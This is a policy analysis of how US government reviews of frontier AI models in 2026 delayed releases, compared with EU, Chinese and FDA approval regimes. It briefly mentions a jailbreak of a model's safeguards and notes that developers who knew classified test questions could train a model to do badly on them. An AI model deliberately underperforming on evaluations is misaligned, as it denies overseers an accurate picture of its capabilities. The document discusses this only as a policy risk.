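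*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an official who said the White House finished the framework by its deadline. The White House has not published the framework. CBS News reported that in September the public still did not know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part.

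Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the government's AI review framework, but most open-source developers have not. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned in June that a classified threshold could let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling anyone. A lab could then learn shortly before launch that a model it believed was exempt is subject to review.

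OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first prominent model to go through a review after the framework was ready. Altman called the process "productive", and OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September. The submission date and the length of the review are not public. Even that information would not be enough to tell how much of any delay came from the government, because OpenAI had also paused some of its work on Astra for its own security reasons.

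Reviews have become harder to follow since then. CAISI stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press story in Independent en Español, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). OpenAI limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to selected security customers on 5 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) describes the company's own access programme and safeguards but does not mention a government review. Because of the confidentiality rules, this omission does not show whether a review took place.

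### How long each model was unavailable

| Model | Period | Days | What the government wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 19 | No access for foreign nationals; Anthropic shut the model off for everyone |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June to 30 June | 18, though some US security firms regained access sooner | The same |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July | 13 | A preview for trusted partners before general availability (a request) |
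| GPT-6 Astra | Before 3 September | Not public | Access for a review (voluntary) |

The first two rows are one case because a single letter covered both models. That leaves two episodes with known lengths, and only the GPT-5.6 episode was a delay before general availability.

These episodes may also be atypical. They became public because the government restricted a model that customers were using or expecting. A review that finished before the planned launch date would have attracted no attention, so the known cases probably overstate the usual delay. They could also understate it if a lab quietly postponed a launch to leave time for a review.

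CAISI's earlier record suggests that testing alone seldom delays a launch. It had been testing unreleased models since 2024, but the GPT-5.6 request in June was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Stan. In June, officials had begun to act on what they feared a model could do.

### Whether releases slowed more widely

If the government's interventions had a wider effect, it might show up in the time between releases. OpenAI's dates make the best series.

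| OpenAI release | Date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77, including 13 of limited preview |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

OpenAI's releases appear to slow after the June order only if the count includes GPT-5.3 Codex, a specialised coding model. With it, the three intervals that ended before the order average 44 days and the two that ended after it average 66.5, a difference of about 22 days per release. Without it, OpenAI made two releases in the 133 days after GPT-5.2 and two more in the next 133 days, so the average is 66.5 days in both periods.

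Even with Codex included, the preview of GPT-5.6 explains little. If the model had become generally available on 26 June and Astra's date had stayed the same, the last two intervals would have been 64 and 69 days. The average would still be 66.5 days, because the preview lengthened one interval and shortened the next by the same amount. If the preview had also delayed Astra by the full 13 days, it would account for 6.5 of the 22 days.

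Chance could also easily produce this pattern. If the order had no effect and the five intervals came in a random sequence, the probability that the last two would average at least as high as they did is one in five. There are ten ways to choose which two come last, and two of them give an average that high because the series contains two intervals of 56 days. Researchers usually call a result significant only if this probability is below one in twenty. With five intervals split this way, it can't be lower than one in ten, however large the true effect.

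Anthropic's record is even less useful for this purpose. The gaps between its Opus releases all ended by May 2026, so they cover only the period before the order. Fable and Mythos then became its top models, and comparing them with Opus would mix the effect of the order with the effect of a change in strategy. Anthropic kept updating both models after the controls ended. At the end of November, it voluntarily paused general releases of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This pause complicates any comparison that runs past that date.

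Google may not be a reliable unreviewed comparison group for Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers publicly known to have faced restrictions. Google also has a testing agreement with CAISI, and it would not have to disclose a review under the framework. If officials reviewed its models too, a similar release pace at Google and OpenAI would not show that reviews had no effect. Chinese developers were outside the US process, but their pace also depends on their access to chips and on what their American rivals release.

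The effect on the best available capability would be too small to detect. At the recent trend in Epoch AI's index, a 13-day delay would lower the best score at any given time by half a point and a 19-day delay by about 0.7 points, far less than the uncertainty in a single model's score.

The case for an effect depends on individual episodes. OpenAI launched a model 13 days after its stated date and gave a government request as the reason. This is good evidence that the request delayed that model, but it does not show how often such delays happen or whether labs now release fewer models a year.

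### Review time, missing criteria and case-by-case treatment

Tests and repairs take time under any rule that requires a review. A company that can't find out what counts as safe enough loses more time by submitting too early or making the wrong changes. Officials can add to the delay by negotiating separately with each company or each customer.

Anthropic spent some of Fable's 19 days building new guardrails after researchers found a way around Mythos's safeguards. Almost any safety standard would have required the same. But the commitments in Lutnick's letter concern Anthropic's future conduct, and another developer could not use them as a pre-launch test. Anthropic and the government apparently negotiated them. There is no public breakdown of how the 19 days were divided between engineering and talks.

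The GPT-5.6 delay looks more like case-by-case treatment. OpenAI said it delayed the release because the government asked it to, mentioned no flaw in the model, and launched almost as soon as it had approval. Officials may have used the 13 days to run tests or to see how the partners fared. But approving access for one customer at a time takes up more of officials' attention than applying a pass mark would.

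While OpenAI was still waiting, Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that officials would refuse every broad release until they had a standard. He doubted they could write a good one soon, because few of them knew the technology and CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. He also argued that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve only the hundred or so companies the government might allow.

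Events went better than Ball predicted. Fable was back within days, and officials cleared GPT-5.6 on 8 July, weeks before the framework was due, so they could evidently approve a model without a written standard. That weakens the claim that a lack of criteria would block releases indefinitely. But it supports Ball's complaint about unpredictability, because outside developers still could not tell why the decision had changed. He compared the situation to the cryptocurrency industry, where even many libertarians came to prefer clear regulation after the government had used its power against them unpredictably.

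### The dispute over licensing

When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would work as an involuntary licensing system, and by late June he thought he had been proved right. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached the same conclusion from the other side of politics. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps gave the president control over which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In the think tank's view, OpenAI's cooperation was hardly voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

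The think tank worries more about abuse. Without public rules, it points out, officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a model and refuse the other, or block one company's model while letting a rival in which the president had invested release its own. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary legal power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

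In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration describes its programme very differently, as a voluntary partnership that gets the best and safest technology into use quickly, and denies that it picks winners and losers. It treated the export controls as a separate matter. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick withdrew them based on an evaluation of the two models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands.

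The government's conduct was probably legally compatible with the order's no-licensing clause, although the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. The clause concerns only what its own section of the order authorises, and a later section preserves powers that agencies hold under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so OpenAI could not have sued under the clause.

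The events of June and July support the critics. Lutnick announced on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export the two models, which means it had needed one since 12 June. OpenAI needed no licence, but it waited for approval before a general launch, as it would have under a licensing law. It is much less certain that the system still works this way after August, because the length and terms of Astra's review are unknown.

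The security concerns also had support outside the administration. Ball thought the government was right to act on them but objected to how it did so. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it used a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire.

### Whether a published common standard would have been faster

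With a published test, OpenAI could have submitted GPT-5.6 in the spring and had an answer before its planned launch on 26 June, which in the best case would have eliminated the 13-day delay. But a standard with a fixed 30-day review might have taken longer than the improvised process. A model submitted on 26 June would have waited until 26 July. To release GPT-5.6 by 9 July, OpenAI would have had to submit it by 9 June. Under the 90-day limit in the May draft, a full-length review would have had to start by 10 April, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.

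The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, involves the same trade-off. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, reviews would last 30 days and could be extended by 30 more, and a developer could launch if the government missed its deadline. Under the bill, OpenAI would have known the latest possible decision date, but it could have been 60 days after submission.

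A published standard would have helped less with Fable, because the problem was discovered after release. A pre-release test might have caught the jailbreak, though testers can't try every way around a safeguard. A rule for problems found after launch could have been more useful. It might have allowed Anthropic to disable only the risky functions, or specified in advance what fix would end the restriction.

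The government can reasonably classify the exact questions in a hacking test. Developers who knew them could train a model to do badly on them, and some questions might reveal weaknesses that the government wants to keep secret. These reasons do not justify hiding the deadline, the steps in the process or the kind of evidence that ends a restriction, which a lab needs to know to set a launch date.

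## Rules that bind every developer in Europe and China

In 2026 US officials dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI one at a time, but the European Union and China already have rules for every company that offers a general-purpose model or a chatbot to their public. The EU makes developers assess the risks of their best models but lets them launch without permission. China makes them register before launching, which works much like getting a licence.

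### What the EU requires before a launch

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, GPT-5 is well above the European threshold.

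A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signing is optional and isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

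The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a few requirements with dates attached:

- The company must finalise its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.
- It must complete a full risk assessment before launch. If it finds a risk unacceptable by its own criteria, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again.
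- It must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, a detailed report on the model by launch day.

If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later. A model could therefore be in use for three weeks before the AI Office has the full test results. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable.

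None of these steps requires the AI Office's approval, so in the delay formula used earlier, the wait for a government reviewer (W) and the government review itself (R) are both zero. The two-week rule is a small obstacle for an established lab, because one framework can cover many models. It could delay a company's first covered model by up to 14 days, if the company finalises the framework on the day it would otherwise have launched.

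The risk assessment required by the code could take much longer than the testing a lab would otherwise have done, for example a month instead of a week. The code reduces repeated work by letting companies reuse earlier assessments that still apply and write one report for several closely related models. But a company that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially alters its capabilities must update the assessment before putting the changed version on the market. This could slow releases at labs that update their models every few weeks.

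Outside testing could also delay releases if companies have to wait for evaluators. The Act does not require third-party evaluations, as CSIS notes, but they are the normal practice under the code, and a company that skips them is expected to justify it. There are two accepted reasons: the model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators doesn't have to stop a launch.

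### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents and access to a model for its own tests, and it can require safeguards. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York.

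The European Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is the power most likely to affect availability, but it applies once a problem has come to light, not as a routine check on each launch. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers as a fallback.

The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska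 chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the safety questions went to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about twenty. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms.

The requests came a few weeks after several well-publicised security incidents at large AI labs, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* points out. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Answering questions about a model already on sale doesn't delay that model's release, but the same safety staff may be needed for the next one.

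Virkkunen would clearly accept some delay. She told reporters that tough competition might now lead companies to release products they have not tested enough, and that proper evaluation takes time. The Commission sent guidance on outside evaluation along with its questions. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she adds that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If the AI Office treats her view as the legal test of acceptable risk, the code could hold back a model without any licensing rule. So far the office has used its formal powers to ask questions.

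### Products that reached Europe late

Europeans have often waited for American AI products. The table lists prominent cases. If a product had an earlier preview, the table uses the date of general availability. Bard's lag is therefore given as 64 days, though it would be 114 counting from the opening of its US waiting list.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Lag in days | Main cause reported |
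|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | 10 May 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 64 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 | Data protection |
| Claude 3 Opus, web app | 4 March 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 71 | Unclear |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 | Digital Markets Act |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Not at launch | Unknown | EU regulation in general |
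| Siri AI on iPhone | 14 September 2026 | Not by mid-October 2026 | At least 31 | Digital Markets Act |

Data protection law, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits how companies may collect and use personal data, including to train models. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data regulator raised concerns, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) cites this case to show how hard the GDPR is for large technology firms. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports an 18-month wait for Meta's assistant. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead requires the largest platforms to open up to competitors.

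None of the delays in the table has a clear link to AI safety duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) listed the AI Act as the law cited in OpenAI's case, the GDPR in Meta's and the DMA in Apple's. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so they could have delayed OpenAI in 2024 only if it was preparing for them early.

Apple's release of Siri AI in the EU suggests that the DMA, rather than AI safety rules, kept the assistant off some devices. Apple withheld it from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU but made it available there on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs as well as phones, so they would not easily explain the difference. The DMA's platform rules apply to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's, and the watch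 needs a paired iPhone.

The delay to Siri AI results from both the law and Apple's own decision, and either Apple or the regulators could shorten it by giving way. Apple says regulators read the DMA as requiring it to give every rival AI system almost unlimited access to a user's device, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. Apple wants time to build protections. A spokesperson told Reuters that the decision to withhold Siri AI was Apple's alone. Ben Wood, an analyst quoted in ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*, says the company has lobbied for months with little progress.

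Besides Siri, current examples include Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots, which were largely missing from the EU in October after launching in the US, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). These are products built around models, though, and Europeans may be able to use the underlying models in other ways. For example, Claude 3 Opus's web app arrived in Europe 71 days late, but European developers could build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.

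### How often models are late

Lists of famous delays exaggerate how common delays are, because nobody reports a launch that happens everywhere at once. Markeviciute (2025) wrote in *Consumer waiting game* that major technology products typically reach the EU three to five months after the US. For language models, the best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI policy research centre GovAI. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and records when each became available in the US, the EU and the UK.

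The researchers found that 11% of the releases (about 41) reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% (about 26) for the UK. They then used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of 68 cases, apparently counting the two markets separately. They attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other problems, such as a lack of computing power or poor support for local languages. Data protection was the main regulatory barrier, especially for models that handle images, audio or video.

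GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's duties for these models covered only the last ten months of the data, and enforcement began after the data ended. In the first five months of 2026, it found no publicly released model that was late in the EU or the UK. If the safety duties alone often made European launches later than American ones, some delays should have appeared in those months.

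The gap between release dates in two markets is an incomplete measure of how a rule affects those dates. Suppose a lab spends three extra weeks on testing to satisfy the European code, then launches worldwide on the same day. Europe's lag behind the US is zero, but customers everywhere have waited three more weeks. A study like GovAI's would not detect this delay. Such a delay is plausible for safety testing because a lab has little reason to test a model for Europeans and sell it untested to Americans, whereas it can more easily solve a privacy problem by leaving Europe out of the launch.

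The reasons for the delayed and withheld releases are also less certain than the number of them. The researchers relied on public explanations, called their attributions tentative and did not put the study through formal peer review. Companies have an interest in blaming regulation, and CEPA reports that many European policymakers think firms slow their launches to make a political point. Differences between companies suggest that business decisions matter. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than twice the four-firm average, although the same laws applied to all four.

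The UK kept most of the EU's data protection law after leaving, so it is a useful comparison. GovAI attributes the lower British rate to gentler enforcement and faster guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, how a regulator applies a rule can matter more than the rule's text. This explanation is uncertain because the UK is also outside the DMA and the AI Act, but GovAI found little sign that those laws caused the difference.

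*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, wants policymakers to consider the risk of delayed access when they design the rules, though he does not argue for scrapping them. Some civil society groups say there is no loss to weigh, according to *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools* (Kroet, 2025). The best argument for their position is that a product that can't yet comply with privacy law would have harmed some of its users, so the wait protects them. This is more convincing for a chatbot trained on people's posts without a proper legal basis than for one that complies but is delayed because the regulator hasn't said what compliance means.

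US export controls caused the most serious interruption to European access in the summer of 2026. While they were in force, customers in the EU lost access to Fable along with everyone else. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

### How registration works in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to models used only for research or inside a company. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this requirement covers almost any general-purpose chatbot.

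The main authority is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. A company applies through the CAC's office in its province, which checks the application and usually tests the service before sending the case to the national office. The application includes the security assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials call the procedure a filing, but a company can't properly open a covered service to the public until the procedure is complete.

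Technical guidance for the test, from February 2024, asked for a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 questions had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of a set of sensitive but permitted questions. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

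A company can run such a test and fix most failures before it applies, which lowers the chance of unexpected changes (p in the delay formula). Chinese officials still have discretion, since whether an answer about politics is "acceptable" depends on the official reading it and can change with events.

The measures set no deadline for a decision on a generative AI service. The older algorithm registry gives officials 30 working days once a file is complete, but lawyers who prepare generative AI filings have generally told clients to expect the whole process to take several months. Much of that time can go to preparing and correcting the documents, so a finished product may not wait that long.

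The CAC has processed far more applications than CAISI has done evaluations. It reported 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, including 238 that year, or about 20 a month. By the end of March 2025 the total was 346. Many of these filings were for small services, and provincial offices share the work. Still, a system that handles 20 filings a month is unlikely to have a long queue just because a few leading labs release a model every two months.

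### From Ernie Bot to routine updates

Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, 168 days later. In between, people needed an invitation to use it. Several other companies, including Zhipu, opened their chatbots to the public on the same day as Baidu or soon after.

The 168 days Baidu waited to open Ernie Bot to everyone are a poor estimate of how long registration takes. The new rules took effect after 152 days, and Baidu launched 16 days later, so most of the wait was for the government to create a procedure. Baidu also used the time to improve the product, so it might not have opened Ernie Bot to everyone in March even without a rule. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

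By 2025, leading Chinese developers were releasing models at about the same pace as American ones.

| Developer | Releases in 2025 | Days between them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 (20 January), V3-0324 (24 March), R1-0528 (28 May), V3.1 (21 August), V3.2-Exp (29 September), V3.2 (1 December) | 63, 65, 85, 39, 63 | 63 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (11 July), K2-0905 (5 September), K2 Thinking (6 November) | 56, 62 | 59 |
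| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4.5 (28 July), GLM-4.6 (30 September), GLM-4.7 (22 December) | 64, 83 | 74 |

OpenAI averaged 53 days between releases from December 2025 to September 2026, and Anthropic averaged 74 for its Opus models. The Chinese companies' averages fall in or near this range even though US chip restrictions make it harder for them to train and run models. Some releases in both the Chinese and American series are updates to existing models.

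A steady delay would leave these intervals unchanged, so they can't rule one out. Comparing the day a company publishes a model's weights with the day the model appears in its Chinese chatbot is more useful. DeepSeek put V3.1 into its app on the day it announced the model. Either it did not need a full new approval for the update, or it had obtained one while it was still finishing the work. It could also have held back the weights until the app was ready, but then rivals that publish only weights should be noticeably faster.

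Registration therefore seems to cause little visible delay when an established company releases a routine update, though a first-time applicant still has to complete the whole process. Foreign companies can find it harder. According to ITPro, Apple left China out of its Siri AI launch and said it was working through "regulatory requirements" there.

The registration rule probably doesn't cover publishing weights, because the measures regulate services offered to the public and a downloadable file is not by itself a service. A business that uses the file to run a public chatbot in China must register that chatbot. So a Chinese lab can release a new model to developers around the world before any official has approved it for ordinary users at home. That gap is tolerable for a government worried about what people read in a chatbot, but it would be a serious flaw in a rule meant to keep hacking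 or biological weapons capabilities from spreading.

### Early delays and routine ones

In both markets, the longest delays came when companies and regulators were still working out what the rules meant. In Europe, GovAI found fewer late releases over time, and in China the months of waiting for Ernie Bot were followed by same-day updates. This supports, but does not prove, the view that a clear common rule delays releases less once firms know the procedure. GovAI points out that the companies also changed from research groups into commercial businesses, with proper compliance departments and more reason to sell everywhere. The Chinese labs matured in the same way.

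An American rule would probably cause similar delays at first, which could be a significant setback at the recent pace of releases. The early delays in Europe and China also suggest that regulators should publish the test well before it becomes compulsory. The EU did something similar when it gave companies a year of informal discussions before enforcement began.

It is much less clear that a review for dangerous capabilities would become as quick as China's registration. Checking whether a chatbot gives forbidden answers mostly means asking it a long list of questions, while finding out whether a model can break into a computer network takes far more skilled work. A content filter can also block a forbidden topic without changing the model, but a dangerous skill may be hard to remove without damaging useful ones.

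The European code covers dangerous capabilities, but developers judge their own results and don't need official approval before launch. A mandatory American test would make developers wait for an official decision, as China does, but on the harder subject of dangerous capabilities. The length of the wait would depend on how quickly officials could judge those capabilities, which officials in Europe and China have not had to do before a launch.

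## What approval rules did to medicines and medical devices

Supporters of mandatory testing for frontier models often point to older industries. Sexton cites medicines, and Anthropic has modelled a proposal on aviation. The main figure on timing for aircraft is Castro's five to nine years for a safety review. The evidence on medicines and medical devices is much better, because economists have spent half a century studying how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves them.

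### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug that its maker had not shown to be safe. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the US market under the existing law, but the scandal persuaded Congress to pass stricter rules. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the 180-day limit.

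*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the number of new drugs before and after the law. It focused on new chemical entities, which contain a single formula that nobody has sold before. Most other new drugs were combinations of existing ones.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
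| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

New chemical entities fell by 61%, from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To measure the law's effect, Peltzman estimated the number that companies would have introduced without it. He assumed that companies want to offer more drugs when people buy more prescriptions and spend more on doctors, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they offer and the number they want to offer. He fitted this model to data from the 15 years up to 1962, then entered the later figures for prescriptions and spending on doctors. The model predicted 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

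The main criticism of Peltzman's method concerns this prediction, which rests on only fifteen annual figures. The method also attributes the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 to the law. The FDA and others argued that researchers were running out of promising opportunities, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to market conditions and predicts a recovery. If introductions had instead stayed at 27 without the law, the law would account for a fall of only 11 a year.

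A comparison with Britain, which doesn't rely on the model, also suggests a large effect. In 1960–61, companies introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities in the US as in Britain, but in 1966–71 they introduced only 0.52 times as many. The US number therefore fell by 54% relative to Britain's, compared with 66% relative to the model's prediction for the same years. A shortage of research opportunities would have affected both countries. Peltzman thought the comparison understated the effect, because British companies also sold in the US and may have dropped drugs that weren't worth testing to American standards.

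The new rules must have led companies to abandon some drugs altogether, not just postpone them. If approval had added three years to every drug, introductions would have fallen for three years and then returned to the old rate. Instead, they were slightly lower in 1967–70 than in 1963–66. A growing delay could also keep the number down, but to cause a 61% fall by itself, the delay would have had to lengthen by more than a year and a half every year. Companies also concentrated on bigger markets. After 1962, important new drugs entered categories that accounted for an average of 3.49% of prescriptions, up from 1.82%.

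Whether patients were worse off depends on which drugs disappeared. If the law had mainly removed useless ones, the remaining new drugs should have sold better than earlier new drugs had. Peltzman found that each important new drug still accounted for about 0.1% of prescriptions. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved on bad ones, and estimated the net cost as equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

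That sales comparison leaves out two important categories, diuretics and oral contraceptives. With them included, the share of prescriptions going to important new drugs fell by only a third, much less than the number of drugs did, so sales per drug did rise. Peltzman replied that these drugs came from research done before the law. His paper also leaves out the law's effect on drug safety, the part most relevant to AI.

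Peltzman had no group of American drugs exempt from the law to compare against. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) had a better comparison, because the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of medical device and not others. The deregulated types then saw more and better new technology, especially from small and inexperienced firms, and Rogers found no measurable rise in serious injuries or deaths. However, the FDA already knew the risks of these devices well. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) compared US device rules with Europe's looser ones. They estimated that American testing requirements were about right, even after allowing for the delay, and that Europe would benefit from more testing.

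### Paying for more reviewers

By the early 1990s, slow reviews had themselves become a problem. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA a fee for each application, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers and commits to deadlines. In *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, Olson reports that the listed fee rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996 and that reviews became 50% faster. At that rate, a review that would have taken 24 months takes 16.

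The law introduced the fees and the deadlines together, so simply comparing review times before and after 1992 can't separate their effects. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of funding for staff mattered much more than its source.

A reviewer of AI models could not expect to save 3.3 months, because its reviews would probably last weeks. But the result supports the earlier point that more testers shorten the queue, and developers could easily pay for them. IFP's larger budget for CAISI was $84 million a year. If the five US labs submitted about 25 models a year, a fee of roughly $3.4 million per model would cover it. For the smallest company in New York's large-developer class, submitting one model a year would cost 0.7% of annual revenue.

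Critics of the FDA have long worried that industry influence leads it to approve drugs too quickly. Fees could create a greater risk of this in AI, because a reviewer that depended on fees from five companies would have even more reason to keep each of them happy. Congress could reduce this risk by setting total fees in law and charging every covered developer, whether or not it gets approval.

For medicines, the benefits of the faster reviews seem to have outweighed the harms. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. Their extreme upper bound was about 56,000 years of life, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the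 benefit. That figure excludes harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

Officials can also work much faster in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent study of the costs of FDA rules, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within 10 months. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of what happened to drugs the agency approved shortly before its deadlines. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures, which KFF Health News reported in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

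The corrected study covers 314 drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Of the 88 drugs approved close to the deadline, 15% had such a problem, compared with 5% of the other 226. The figures in the original version were 14% and 3%.

The deadline may not have caused all of this difference. Reviewers with doubts about a drug are likely to use all the time they have, so approvals of risky drugs could cluster just before the deadline even if nobody rushes. But a reviewer who has run out of time may also approve a drug with a question still open. Carpenter and other colleagues returned to the subject in 2012, and Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. If the deadline caused the whole difference,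 it led to severe problems with about nine of the 88 drugs.

A deadline for AI reviews could weaken scrutiny more than the FDA's does, depending on what happens if reviewers miss it. If the FDA misses its 10-month target, the drug still can't go on sale. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could launch if the government missed its deadline, which is closer to the drug law before 1962. An overworked AI reviewer could then let a model through by not finishing the tests. Keeping the model off the market until the review is complete would prevent this, but then the deadline would no longer limit the delay.

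### The first product of a kind

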